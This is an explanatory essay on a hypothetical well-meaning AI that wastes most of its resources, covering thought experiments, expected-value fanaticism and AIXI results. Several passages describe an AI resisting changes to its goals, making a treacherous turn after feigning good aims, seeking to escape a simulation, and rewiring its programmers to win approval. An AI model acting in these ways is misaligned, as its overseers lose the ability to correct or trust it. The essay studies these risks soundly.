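# A friendly but ineffective AI: why it might waste most of its resources, and whether to shut it down

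## An AI that means well and wastes most of what it controls

An ineffective friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that has good aims for people but puts only a small share of its resources to good use. For example, an AI might control most of the world's computers, power stations and factories, and use 1% of them to cure diseases and prevent wars. It might use the other 99% for a calculation nobody needs, such as computing more digits of pi. People would be healthier and safer than ever before, but the AI could do far more for them.

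If they shut it down, a better AI could take its place, but so could a much worse one. Researchers have written about parts of this problem since 2001, usually while discussing something else.

### The terms

The term "friendly AI" goes back to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He also imagined a "perfectly Friendly" AI that would act as well in charge of a solar system as in charge of a city's traffic, where it would send cars to whichever side of the road in fact led to fewer accidents. Here, "friendly" describes what an AI is trying to do for people, not how well it does it. The AI in the 1% case is friendly in this sense because its aims are good, though it falls far short of Yudkowsky's perfect AI.

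The *useful share*, written x, is the fraction of the AI's resources that produces anything of value. In the running case, x is 0.01. Often the AI wastes resources because it does too much of something, not because the activity itself is useless. Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, gives an example in *A Map*, a 2015 chart of ways AI could fail. He writes that a thousand paperclips are good to have, a trillion are useless, and 10 to the power of 30 would threaten human existence.

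The *value of the outcome*, written v, measures how good the result is. The best achievable future scores 1 and human extinction scores 0, so anything worse than extinction is negative. v can differ greatly from the useful share, x. If what matters most is that the people now alive have long and peaceful lives, an AI with a useful share of 0.01 might produce an outcome with a v of 0.9. If value is proportional to the number of good lives that the resources could support, v would be closer to 0.01 for the same AI.

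A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. An AI that scores one point per cured patient will prefer a plan that cures 1,000 people to one that cures 900. The rule can differ from what the AI's makers intended. Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a utility function that could be satisfied by tiny smiley faces spread across the solar system.

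"On average" refers to *expected value*, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A treatment with an even chance of curing 1,000 people or nobody has an expected value of 500 cures, so a treatment that cures 600 for certain is better on average. But if the stakes are large enough, an option can have the higher expected value however unlikely it is to succeed. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares saving one life for certain with a tiny probability of bringing about infinitely many future lives, and expected value theory favours the second option.

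A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has seen any evidence. Someone with an unfamiliar coin might start by giving a 99% chance that it is fair, then revise that figure as they see the results of tosses. If they start by giving a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no results will change it.

A *singleton* is a single agent with lasting control over the world's most important decisions, such as a world government without rivals or an AI that has outgrown every competitor. The second is the main path for advanced AI that Turchin and Denkenberger consider in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. If people shut down the AI in the 1% case, its *successor* is the next AI of comparable power, whether the same team builds it from corrected code or an army builds it from scratch.

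The successor might be a *near miss*, an AI built to be friendly but with a small error that makes the outcome very bad. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a post from 2012 or slightly earlier on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that loves mankind, concludes through a long chain of reasoning that mankind is like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy until they die. The post argues more generally that near misses can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never tried to make them friendly.

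### Three AIs that look similar

An indifferent AI can look much the same from outside. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a singleton that ignores humanity and moves its work into space, leaving behind an "AI nanny" to stop people from building a competitor. Life on Earth might go on as before, at least until the AI built a shell of collectors around the Sun that shaded the planet. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin tries to persuade a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips, to preserve human lives and imitate a benevolent AI with a very small part of its resources. If the message worked, the AI would use 1% of its resources for people and the rest for paperclips.

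The paperclip maximizer gives up the 1% only because doing so serves its goal, and it has every reason to stop once that is no longer true. The friendly AI cares about people for their own sake, so the wasted 99% is a failure by its own standard. Pointing out the waste might therefore help with the friendly AI, but not with the paperclip maximizer.

Weak AIs raise a different problem, because their developers can retrain or replace them without considering what will happen to the world in the meantime. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that largely wants to help and cannot plausibly overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce any risk. The post calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation". Such waste can matter a good deal, but the 1% case requires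 an AI that controls so much that both its waste and its removal have large consequences.

The AI might also be pretending to mean well. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a paperclip maximizer, an AI that maximizes smiles and a really benevolent AI would behave almost the same way early on, since each must first survive and gather resources. Good conduct at that stage is therefore weak evidence of good aims. An AI that is biding its time may later make what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "treacherous turn" against its creators, and a calculation that looks pointless could be preparation for it. The 1% case stipulates that the AI's aims are good, but people who faced such an AI could not take that for granted.

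### Why the choice is hard

Even at 1%, this AI is much better than nothing. Shutting it down would bring back the wars and diseases it now prevents, and perhaps other harms. Turchin and Denkenberger regard superintelligent AI as the best chance of controlling mature biotechnology, which could otherwise give thousands of people the means to make new pathogens. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but anyone who shares it will count the absence of a capable AI as a danger in itself.

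The value of such an AI depends heavily on whether the useful 1% includes protection against other AIs. In *How much friendliness is enough*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant distinguishes a powerful agent that doesn't kill anyone and does something useful from an agent that people can trust to build the future on its own. The participant adds that a merely non-lethal AI does nothing to stop somebody else from building an unfriendly one. An AI that cures diseases but leaves its rivals alone may therefore help people only for a while, and one that also protects them from other AIs is worth far more.

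But an AI that guards against dangerous new AIs may block all new AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger's indifferent singleton blocks them for its own security, and a friendly singleton could do the same to protect people, who might otherwise build something terrible. It would then block better designs as well as near misses, and the waste would last as long as the AI did.

Replacing it, meanwhile, is a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present outcome is worth 0.3. A successor has a 50% chance of reaching 0.9, a 30% chance of causing extinction, and a 20% chance of being a near miss worth −1. The expected value of replacement is then

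0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.25.

Keeping the wasteful AI comes out slightly ahead, although the most likely successor is three times as good. But nobody knows these probabilities to within ten percentage points, and moving ten points from the near miss to extinction raises the sum to 0.35, which favours replacement.

It also matters whether the AI is *corrigible*, meaning ready to let people correct it or switch it off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a corrigible AI as one that submits to being destroyed or reprogrammed, accepting that it was probably flawed and that the next attempt will be better. In the 1% case the AI is clearly flawed, but people don't know whether the next attempt will be better. Even if the AI doesn't resist, they still have to decide whether to shut it down.

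### Shutdowns that people can and cannot undo

The gamble would be less frightening if people could reverse it. *The kill switch* (2016), an essay on the blog Conscious Entities, questions the old reassurance that people can always pull the plug on a computer. Shutting down a computer that runs air traffic control would leave somebody to land the planes with pencil and paper. The essay recommends preparing simpler backup systems, and tools that people can take away from the central AI and work by hand.

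Shutting down a singleton would require enormous preparation. Turchin and Denkenberger write that if one halted, critical infrastructure, brain implants, clouds of microscopic robots and the defence against other AIs might stop working. Military drones could carry on without central supervision and start wars. They have accidental halts in mind, but a deliberate shutdown would cut off the same systems, and they think the danger grows as the singleton becomes more advanced.

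For this decision, a shutdown counts as reversible if people can restart the same AI, with the same aims and the same control, before any lasting harm has happened. A saved copy of the program is not enough if a rival has seized power in the meantime or patients who depended on the AI have died. A week's pause with working backups can serve as an experiment, but a shutdown that lets a successor take over may be final, even if the engineers meant it as a pause.

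An AI is much easier to stop early. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan was for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. If the young AI found human wishes too contradictory or unpredictable to work out, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. The attempt would then fail "visibly and safely". Stopping can be safe at that stage because little depends on a young AI, whereas the AI in the 1% case is already keeping the peace.

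A safeguard can also fail when people need it. *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI*, another LessWrong post, examines a scheme in which a computed projection of one person's judgement can veto an AI's launch. It describes a failure in which the procedure relies on a wrong and unexamined assumption about what a human mind is, and the veto never triggers.

### Where the question comes from

No known text states the whole dilemma. Its parts appeared separately over nearly two decades, beginning with *Creating Friendly AI*, which mentions an AI that converts the solar system into computing material to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and exterminates humanity in the process. The 1% case also involves a runaway calculation, but in it people survive.

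Some of the earliest descriptions of useless friendly AIs were jokes. Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *HUMOR* (2003) gives a table of failures for a role-playing game. Players whose friendly AI has gone wrong roll three ten-sided dice to learn their fate. A 17 means the AI announces that its tiny machines will permeate the Earth within seven minutes, but nothing has happened when the time is up. A 20 means it grants wishes for one hour and then falls silent permanently. A 27 means it grants wishes by post, for a $25 fee, after a 30-day review.

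*SIAI CV critique*, a reply to Yudkowsky's 2004 plan by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, raises the problem of the successor. It considers a friendly AI that cannot reliably work out what humanity wants and therefore decides not to create superintelligent minds. Hibbard asks how this prevents others from creating them by different means. His question concerns an AI that declines to act, not one that acts wastefully, but it is the closest early approach to the dilemma.

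The LessWrong debates of about 2010 to 2012 added the idea of a near miss and the distinction between a harmless AI and a trustworthy one. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a post from those debates, remarks in parentheses that a superhuman AI would need to divert only "very little effort to charity" to be the best thing that ever happened to humanity. The post offers this as a reason to worry less about AIs that nobody had designed to be friendly, but it also explains why people might hesitate to shut down an AI that gave them 1%.

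Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of 2018, which grew out of Turchin's earlier map, is the broadest attempt to put such failures in order. It sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is:

| Level of AI | Abilities | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Strong in particular fields; does not improve itself | Computer viruses that attack infrastructure; drone swarms |
| Young | Slightly above human level; improves itself but must still fight for survival | An AI that starts a disaster to escape its makers or stop its rivals |
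| Mature | Controls the Earth, later perhaps much of the galaxy | Paperclip and smile maximizers; cold war between two AIs; an AI that halts |

The other dimension is who, if anyone, causes the catastrophe. Humans may cause it through error, terrorism or reckless profit-seeking, or the AI may cause it through bugs or misdirected aims. It may also come from a conflict among several agents, or from no agent at all, as when a disaster strikes that an AI could have averted had it existed.

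Two groups of failures have their own headings. "Failures of benevolent AI" includes AIs that take commands too literally, make people happy against their will, or go to war with each other over rival ideas of the good. Late-stage halting covers a singleton that stops because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem, or because it has finished its task. Turchin and Denkenberger think halting is improbable. They note that an AI stuck in an endless loop would look to outsiders as if it had halted, and that even subtle corruption of an AI's reward system could drastically reduce its usefulness.

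The 1% case falls between these headings, since the AI's aims are good and it has not stopped. It is also outside the classification's scope, because Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe and deliberately exclude damage to humanity's future potential. Everyone may survive and flourish under an ineffective friendly AI, and the only loss is what the other 99% of its resources could have achieved.

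That leaves three questions. Can anyone show that a sufficiently rational agent would not waste its resources this way, and so rule such an AI out? If not, how bad is the waste, given that the people living under the AI are doing well? And should they keep the AI, try to repair it, or shut it down and take their chances with a successor?

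## Thought experiments: how good aims can lead to mostly useless activity

Nobody has built an AI like the one in the 1% case, so the accounts of how one could arise are thought experiments. A writer imagines an AI with a certain goal, belief or way of making decisions, then works out what it would do with great power. If the reasoning holds, such an AI is conceivable, but thought experiments can't show how likely it is. That depends on how people will build AI and what they will test before relying on it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe and leave their relative probabilities to future work.

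The fault can lie in the AI's goal, in its beliefs, or in the rule it uses to turn them into decisions. A charity might waste its money because the founder wanted a monument, because he misjudged what poor people need, or because he spent it all on lottery tickets. He would be glad to be corrected if he had misjudged what people need, but not if he wanted the monument.

### A goal with a piece missing

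Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that human values have many parts and that losing a single one could leave the future almost worthless. One of his examples is a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one extremely good experience and replay it until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares losing one value to getting one digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend.

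Another of his imaginary minds knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one of these gaps would be fatal, but not that all of them would be.

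In its strongest form, the argument implies an outcome worse than the 1% case, because a mind that never gets bored wastes everything. For a wasteful AI to still look after people, its goal needs at least two parts. Suppose its makers want it to keep everyone who is now alive healthy and safe and, beyond that, to create as much good experience as it can. It scores the first part by counting the people who are doing well, which can't exceed the total number of people. It scores the second by adding up moments of joy, with no upper limit and no penalty for repeats.

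In one thought experiment, an AI uses 1% of its resources to care for everyone, and living people have no complaint about how it treats them. Doing more for them wouldn't raise its score, so it uses the other 99% to replay the best moment it has found. With a goal like this, most of the resources go to the part where more resources can always raise the score, so a mistake in that part causes most of the waste.

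Putting boredom back in would help only if the makers defined it correctly. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, reposted a summary of another essay by Yudkowsky, who argues that people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking but do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, and that changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a different game. An AI with a cruder test of novelty could change one pixel each time it replayed the level and count every replay as new.

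Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not come to dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An AI that wants to run hospitals well will experiment while it might still find a better method, then use the best one indefinitely. Bored humans want novelty for its own sake, but he thinks the vast majority of possible agents that maximize expected utility would lack this kind of boredom.

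But people won't pick an AI at random from all the possible ones. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI copied in detail from a human brain might inherit human motives, which would presumably include boredom. He adds that the copying, or later improvements to the AI, could easily corrupt those motives.

An AI could also be wrong about whom it should serve. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might count animals, unborn people or computers as "humans", and they fear it would then destroy humanity to protect some future civilization. A milder AI that counted computers as humans would look after both people and computers, and spend most of its resources on idle machines. Many people would not call it a waste if the AI spent those resources on animals instead.

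### Making sure, for ever

Some AIs would finish a useful job and then never stop checking it. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on his 2014 book, explains it with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always serve that goal better by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by doing nothing.

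Bostrom had described the same behaviour in his 2012 paper, with 32 paperclips. The AI checks that the paperclips meet the specification, corrects any fault, and then keeps testing them to be more certain. Suppose it scores one point for success and is 99.9% sure after the first check. If each further test removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the next test adds 0.0009 points to its expected score and the one after that adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an AI that loses no points for testing never has a reason to stop. If each further test deducted one millionth of a point, the AI would stop after the third.

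A friendly AI could do the same. Suppose its task is to end war and cure disease, and it has done both. It can still search for hidden weapons, model mutations that have never occurred, and guard the machines that do this work. Bostrom considers an AI whose goals concern only its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, so that it could keep strengthening the planet's defences and build computers to work out better ways to use the planet. This could continue indefinitely, even as the benefits shrank, because each new load of resources would be easier to acquire than the last.

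Such an AI comes close to the 1% case, except that its work goes from useful to useless gradually. The first ring of defences might save everyone from a hostile AI, but the millionth almost certainly won't. No single ring is clearly the first wasteful one, so people could disagree for a long time about when to intervene.

Bostrom states that the AI keeps testing only while no other action has a higher expected utility. If it could do more good for people, it would do that instead of counting paperclips again. The danger of repeated testing is therefore greatest for an AI whose good aims have an end, such as caring for the people now alive. An AI with open-ended aims may instead keep investing and never use what it has built, a problem the next section discusses.

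Letting the AI stop when a result is good enough would help, but it would not require the AI to stop. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one participant recalls the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they accept a workable answer and move on to the next problem. Another suggests that 89% to 95% certainty should be sufficient, with limits on the energy and space the AI may use. A plan that fills the galaxy with testing machines also gives at least 95% certainty, so the certainty threshold alone does not rule it out. The limits on energy and space would do more to prevent waste, provided the AI respects them.

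The post also mentions short time horizons. An AI that cares only about the coming year gains little from machinery that will take a century to build and has little reason to prevent a disaster due in ten years.

### One chance in a trillion

An AI with the right goal and accurate beliefs can still waste nearly everything if it always chooses the highest expected value. Suppose it has two uses for its spare resources. It can give ten billion people another hundred healthy years each, a total of 10¹² good years, and this is certain to work. Or it can search for an unknown law of physics that would supply the energy for 10³⁰ good years. It puts the chance of success at one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². The expected value of the search is

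10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁸ good years,

a million times that of the certain option. Even if the AI has overestimated the chance by a factor of 100,000, the search is still ten times better. So it searches, and almost certainly finds nothing.

An AI that strictly followed this rule would take the useful 1% as well. People would go on living well only if the search depended on them, or if the makers guaranteed them a share that the AI was not allowed to use.

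Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. If the victim admits even a tiny chance that the promise is true, a large enough reward makes the offer look worth taking. The mugger can easily promise a thousand times more, and the victim would then have to be a thousand times more doubtful to find the offer as unattractive as before. An AI can face the same problem without a mugger, because it can think up enormous rewards itself.

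The results can be much worse than waste. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a small probability of infinite human suffering in the future, which might justify killing everyone now. Whether the AI wastes its resources or kills people depends on which remote possibility it assigns the largest number. People living under an AI that only wastes resources can't be sure that its next calculation will have the same result.

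Following such hopes isn't obviously a mistake. Philosophers call the willingness to do so fanaticism, and Wilkinson defends it. A well-known argument for it proceeds by small steps. Someone certain of 10¹² good years could exchange them for a 99% chance of ten times as many, which most people would think a good trade. They could then keep trading, each time accepting 99% of the previous chance for ten times the previous prize. After about 2,750 trades, the chance of winning anything is one in a trillion. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original certainty.

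Few people would give up a trillion good years for that gamble. But anyone who rejects it must either reject one of the trades leading to it or have circular preferences. Rejecting a trade means that, at some point, they don't think ten times as much good is worth losing a hundredth of the chance they had. If they instead accept every trade but still prefer the start to the finish, somebody could lead them through the same trades forever, charging a small fee for each.

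Engineers could avoid this result by capping the AI's utility function. If no outcome can count for more than 10¹⁵ good years, the search is worth at most 1,000 good years, far less than the certain option. But an AI that had reached the cap would see no benefit in saving another billion people. Like the AI with the paperclips, it could only try to become more certain of what it had achieved.

Ignoring very small probabilities can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI disregards any chance below one in a billion, and each use of a machine has a one in ten billion chance of killing everyone. The AI will use the machine freely, and after ten billion uses the chance that everyone is dead is about 63%.

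These thought experiments don't show that a real AI would chase remote hopes. The argument applies only to an AI that calculates expected value explicitly, puts no upper limit on value, never ignores a probability for being too small, and trusts its own estimates of tiny probabilities. Greater intelligence would not protect such an AI, because it would think of more remote hopes and calculate their value more accurately.

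### Living in a simulation

A friendly AI might also waste its resources because it wrongly believes that it lives in a computer simulation. It might follow the argument in a comment under *Superintelligence 12* that if there are 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion apparently real ones, anyone who can't tell which they are should put the chance of being simulated at 90%. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI may take this possibility seriously, and that its actions would then depend on the kind of simulation it thought it was in. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine simulations nested inside one another, with an AI that tries to please the owners at as many levels as possible, or to escape.

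A friendly AI that suspects it is in a simulation might try to protect people by keeping the simulation's owners interested. If the owners switched off the simulation, everyone the AI cares about would disappear, so preventing this might seem more urgent than curing another disease. Since the AI doesn't know what the owners like, it might stage elaborate displays or arrange stars into messages. It might also search the laws of physics for programming errors that offer a way out. It would still treat people well, partly because the owners might be watching, but if there are no owners, the displays, messages and search achieve nothing.

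The AI could look for evidence about whether it is in a simulation, but it might not find any that settles the question. One participant in the same discussion suggests holding a second mirror up to a bathroom mirror, because a simulated world would cut off the reflections after a certain number. Another replies that such tests work only for an AI that knows what real physics looks like. An AI that had always lived in a simulation would assume its physics was real. The next section considers a harder case, an AI whose prior gives it a reason never to experiment.

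People might even give the AI good reason to believe it is in a simulation. Another participant thinks nested simulated worlds are one of the more promising ways to test an AI safely, because the AI would never know whether it had reached the real world, and so would never know when to turn on its makers. But an AI raised this way would have seen several convincing worlds turn out to be fake, so after its release it might keep performing for testers who were no longer watching.

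An error about consciousness could waste just as much. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an AI that replaces people with computer copies that have no experiences. A gentler AI might leave living people alone and fill its spare computers with trillions of simulated happy lives. This might be the best thing that has ever happened if the simulated people can feel, but it is worthless if they can't. The AI has the same good aims in both cases, and people watching its computers may be unable to tell which case they are in.

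### An infinite universe

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare actions when the world may contain infinite value. If the universe goes on forever with much the same mix of stars and planets, it may have infinitely many happy people. Adding or removing ten billion leaves the total infinite. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an AI that tries to raise the total might conclude that any goal is useless, because the total stays the same whether or not it acts.

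If the AI gives even a 1% probability to the universe being infinite, the expected total is infinite for every action, since 1% of infinity is still infinity. If the universe also contains infinitely many people who suffer, the AI has to subtract one infinity from another, which has no definite answer.

Such an AI has no reason to prefer curing a disease to computing digits of pi. Its actions may depend on something its makers never thought about, such as which option comes first in a list. It might halt. It might also do something arbitrary with most of its computers while simple programs it set up earlier kept the hospitals running, and people would then be in the 1% case.

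A natural fix is to have the AI count only the difference it makes. Curing a disease helps the same number of people no matter how many others live too far away for any telescope to see. This works for ordinary choices, but not when the AI has a small chance of affecting infinitely many people. That chance outweighs every finite good, so the AI would go back to pursuing very unlikely outcomes. Its makers could instead have it give distant people less weight, but then how much a person matters would depend on where they live.

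Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a similar problem for an AI whose goal is to make humans immortal. If the AI believes the universe must eventually end, it may score all its efforts at zero because none can achieve that goal. The problem comes as much from the all-or-nothing goal as from the belief. An AI that scored a point for each year of healthy life would still have useful work to do.

### Philosophical landmines

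Turchin and Denkenberger call ideas like these "philosophical landmines", a term they take from a 2013 LessWrong post. A landmine is an abstract idea that could make an advanced AI halt, go into an endless loop or become dangerous. Besides simulations and infinite value, they list several others:

| Landmine | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Moral nihilism | It reasons that no observation can prove a goal right, and decides that its own goals are arbitrary |
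| Contradictory goals | It finds that its goal system is logically inconsistent |
| Limits of proof | It cannot prove important facts about a future version of itself |
| "Cartesian crisis" | It has no inner experience, so it cannot conclude "I think, therefore I am", and starts to doubt that it exists |

They think moral nihilism is an especially likely problem for an AI that can modify its own goals, such as the one in Yudkowsky's 2004 plan.

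They are mainly concerned with AIs that stop. An AI might instead keep working on the problem, and in a friendly AI this could look like prudence. Because a mistake about its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards, it might use 99% of its computers to work on the question before attempting anything large. People outside would find this hard to distinguish from any other endless calculation.

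People meet most of these ideas in a first philosophy course and still carry on with their lives, so a mind can evidently function with unanswered questions about its goals and existence. The AIs most at risk are those that must settle such a question before they can act, and nobody has shown that advanced AIs have to work that way.

### Would a clever AI notice the absurdity?

Loosemore (2014) rejects this style of argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an AI that sets out to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that an AI intelligent enough to do that against all resistance would also be intelligent enough to see that something had gone wrong.

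The AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut a line of reasoning short. If its programmers told it that they didn't want the drip, that would be strong evidence that it had made a mistake. It could carry on only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". No coherent AI could accept this doctrine while knowing how fallible it was. He expects the AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider more of the context. By the same reasoning, the AI in the 1% case would listen when people told it that nobody needed more digits of pi.

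Loosemore thinks the stories depend on a particular design, in which an AI reasons by logic from explicit statements and maximizes a number. He favours systems made of many small parts that adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once. In 2014 he wrote that the world's seven billion or so humans were working examples of such systems, and that no logical AI could yet function in the real world. Today's language models are neural networks, which resemble his preferred design more than the logical one. That weakens the case for expecting his "nanny", but it doesn't show that such systems repair their own goals.

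The usual reply is that an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make you smile. It knows that you wanted to be happy, but its goal is still to make you smile. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

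He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man will choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. His preference is bizarre, and perhaps irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning, and more skill would only make him better at moving his pain to Tuesdays.

An AI with a strange final goal also has a reason to keep it. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it will usually resist changes to them. The mind without boredom may know that people would hate its endless replay. But if it rewrote itself to want novelty, it would get less of the one thing it values, and it has no other goal that would make the change worthwhile.

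This reply works against Loosemore when the fault is in the AI's goal. An AI that knows its reasoning is fallible has grounds to doubt its conclusions about the world, but its final goal isn't one of those conclusions. The reply also applies to the AI that keeps testing its paperclips. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't cover how easy it would be to build an AI with a given goal.

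The AI that bets on one chance in a trillion fits neither side's account. It cares about the same things as the people who object, and it already agrees that it will almost certainly fail. If they ask it to adopt a more cautious rule, it will judge the request by its current rule and find that the change would reduce the expected number of good years by 10¹⁸.

The reply to Loosemore is much weaker if the AI shares people's aims and is wrong only about the facts. Such an AI wants to know about its mistakes. If people can show it that simulated minds feel nothing, or give it a sound way to compare actions in an infinite universe, it has good reason to change course. Loosemore is most convincing here, but people may have no such evidence to give. An AI that thinks it is in a simulation would expect the people in it to protest whether it was right or wrong, so their protests would be little evidence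 of a mistake.

An AI's makers could try to give it the main goal of having the goals they really intended. Bostrom allows that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become an agent moved by compassion. An AI with this main goal would treat a missing sense of boredom as a factual mistake about what its makers intended, and correct it. But the makers would have to specify the main goal correctly. Loosemore quotes a warning from Yudkowsky that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would have to check before rewiring them. He is right if the AI must check before everything it does. But if it is only rewarded for their approval, rewiring them may still be the easiest way to get it.

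## Mathematical results: whether a theory of rational agents can exclude waste

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several exact standards of rational action and proved what follows for an agent that meets them. None of these standards excludes useless activity on its own, so building an AI to meet one would not guarantee that engineers avoid the 1% case. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the agent's goal, its prior or its environment, and those assumptions usually allow waste.

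### Consistent preferences

The best-known standard comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It sets four conditions for an agent that chooses among gambles. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it must rank some mixture of A and C exactly equal to B (continuity). And if it ranks A above B, replacing B with A in a larger gamble must make that gamble better for the agent (independence).

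They proved that any agent meeting these conditions has a utility function u such that it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when

E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)],

where E stands for the expected value. Nothing in the four conditions limits what u can reward. The AI in the previous section that cares for everyone with 1% of its resources and replays one good moment with the rest can meet all four. So can an AI that spends the rest on digits of pi, if its goal gives points for them.

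Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem applies to real agents. The usual argument for applying it is that an inconsistent agent will lose money to anyone who offers it the right trades, as with the circular preferences in the previous section. This argument works well against circular preferences but less well against incomplete ones. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, even if the salary in medicine rises slightly. A trader could try to move them from the better-paid medical job to music, and then from music to the same medical job at the old salary. But if they never accept something worse than an option they have already turned down, they will refuse the second trade and nobody can exploit them.

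Critics also object that the theorem rules out almost no behavior if outcomes can be whole histories. For example, a robot that drives in circles maximizes a utility function that gives one point for driving in those circles. Today's language models may contradict themselves when a question is reworded, so it isn't clear that they have the kind of preferences the theorem requires.

This dispute matters little for the 1% case. If the theorem applies to advanced AIs, they will pursue some goal consistently, but that goal may be mostly useless. If it doesn't apply, they have even more ways to waste resources.

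### A prior that forbids experiments

Suppose, then, that the goal is right and the agent only has to learn how to achieve it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for this task. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives a positive probability to every world that a computer program could generate, often with more weight on worlds that shorter programs can generate. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful test because its flaws can't be due to a lack of computing power.

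AIXI can still settle for very little. Imagine an agent that gets a reward of 0.1 a step for idling. It gives 95% to the belief that any other act would end all reward for ever, and 5% to the truth, which is that another act would bring a reward of 1 at every step. Its discount factor is 0.99, so it counts each step's reward as 99% of the same reward one step earlier. Its two options are then worth

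idling: 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 × 100 = 10

trying: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.

So it idles and receives 0.1. Because both beliefs predicted exactly this reward, the agent still gives 95% to the first one and faces the same choice at the next step. It idles for ever and never learns that it could have had ten times as much.

Making the agent more patient doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.999, idling is worth 100 and trying is worth 50. The agent would try only if it assigned the fear a probability below 90%, or if the reward for idling were less than 0.05 per step.

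Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any routine π a computer can follow, there is a prior that can make AIXI keep following it. They call this a "dogmatic prior". It still gives every computable world a positive probability. If values are scaled so that the best possible is 1, then for any positive number ε, the prior can be chosen so that following π is the only optimal action as long as AIXI has followed π so far and expects more than ε from continuing.

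To prove it, they take an ordinary prior mixture of worlds, ξ, and build a second world, ν. In ν, everything happens as ξ predicts until the agent departs from π, after which every reward is 0. They then combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same things, so no observation can change the agent's share of belief in ξ, which stays at ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π can therefore be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, whereas following π is worth more than ε. In the example, ε is about 0.053 and idling is worth 0.1.

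The condition that the routine must yield more than ε matters a great deal for a friendly AI. An AI that keeps everyone healthy with 1% of its resources has a lot to lose, so its success gives it a reason never to experiment with the other 99%. If its routine achieved nothing, it would risk nothing by trying something else, and would do so.

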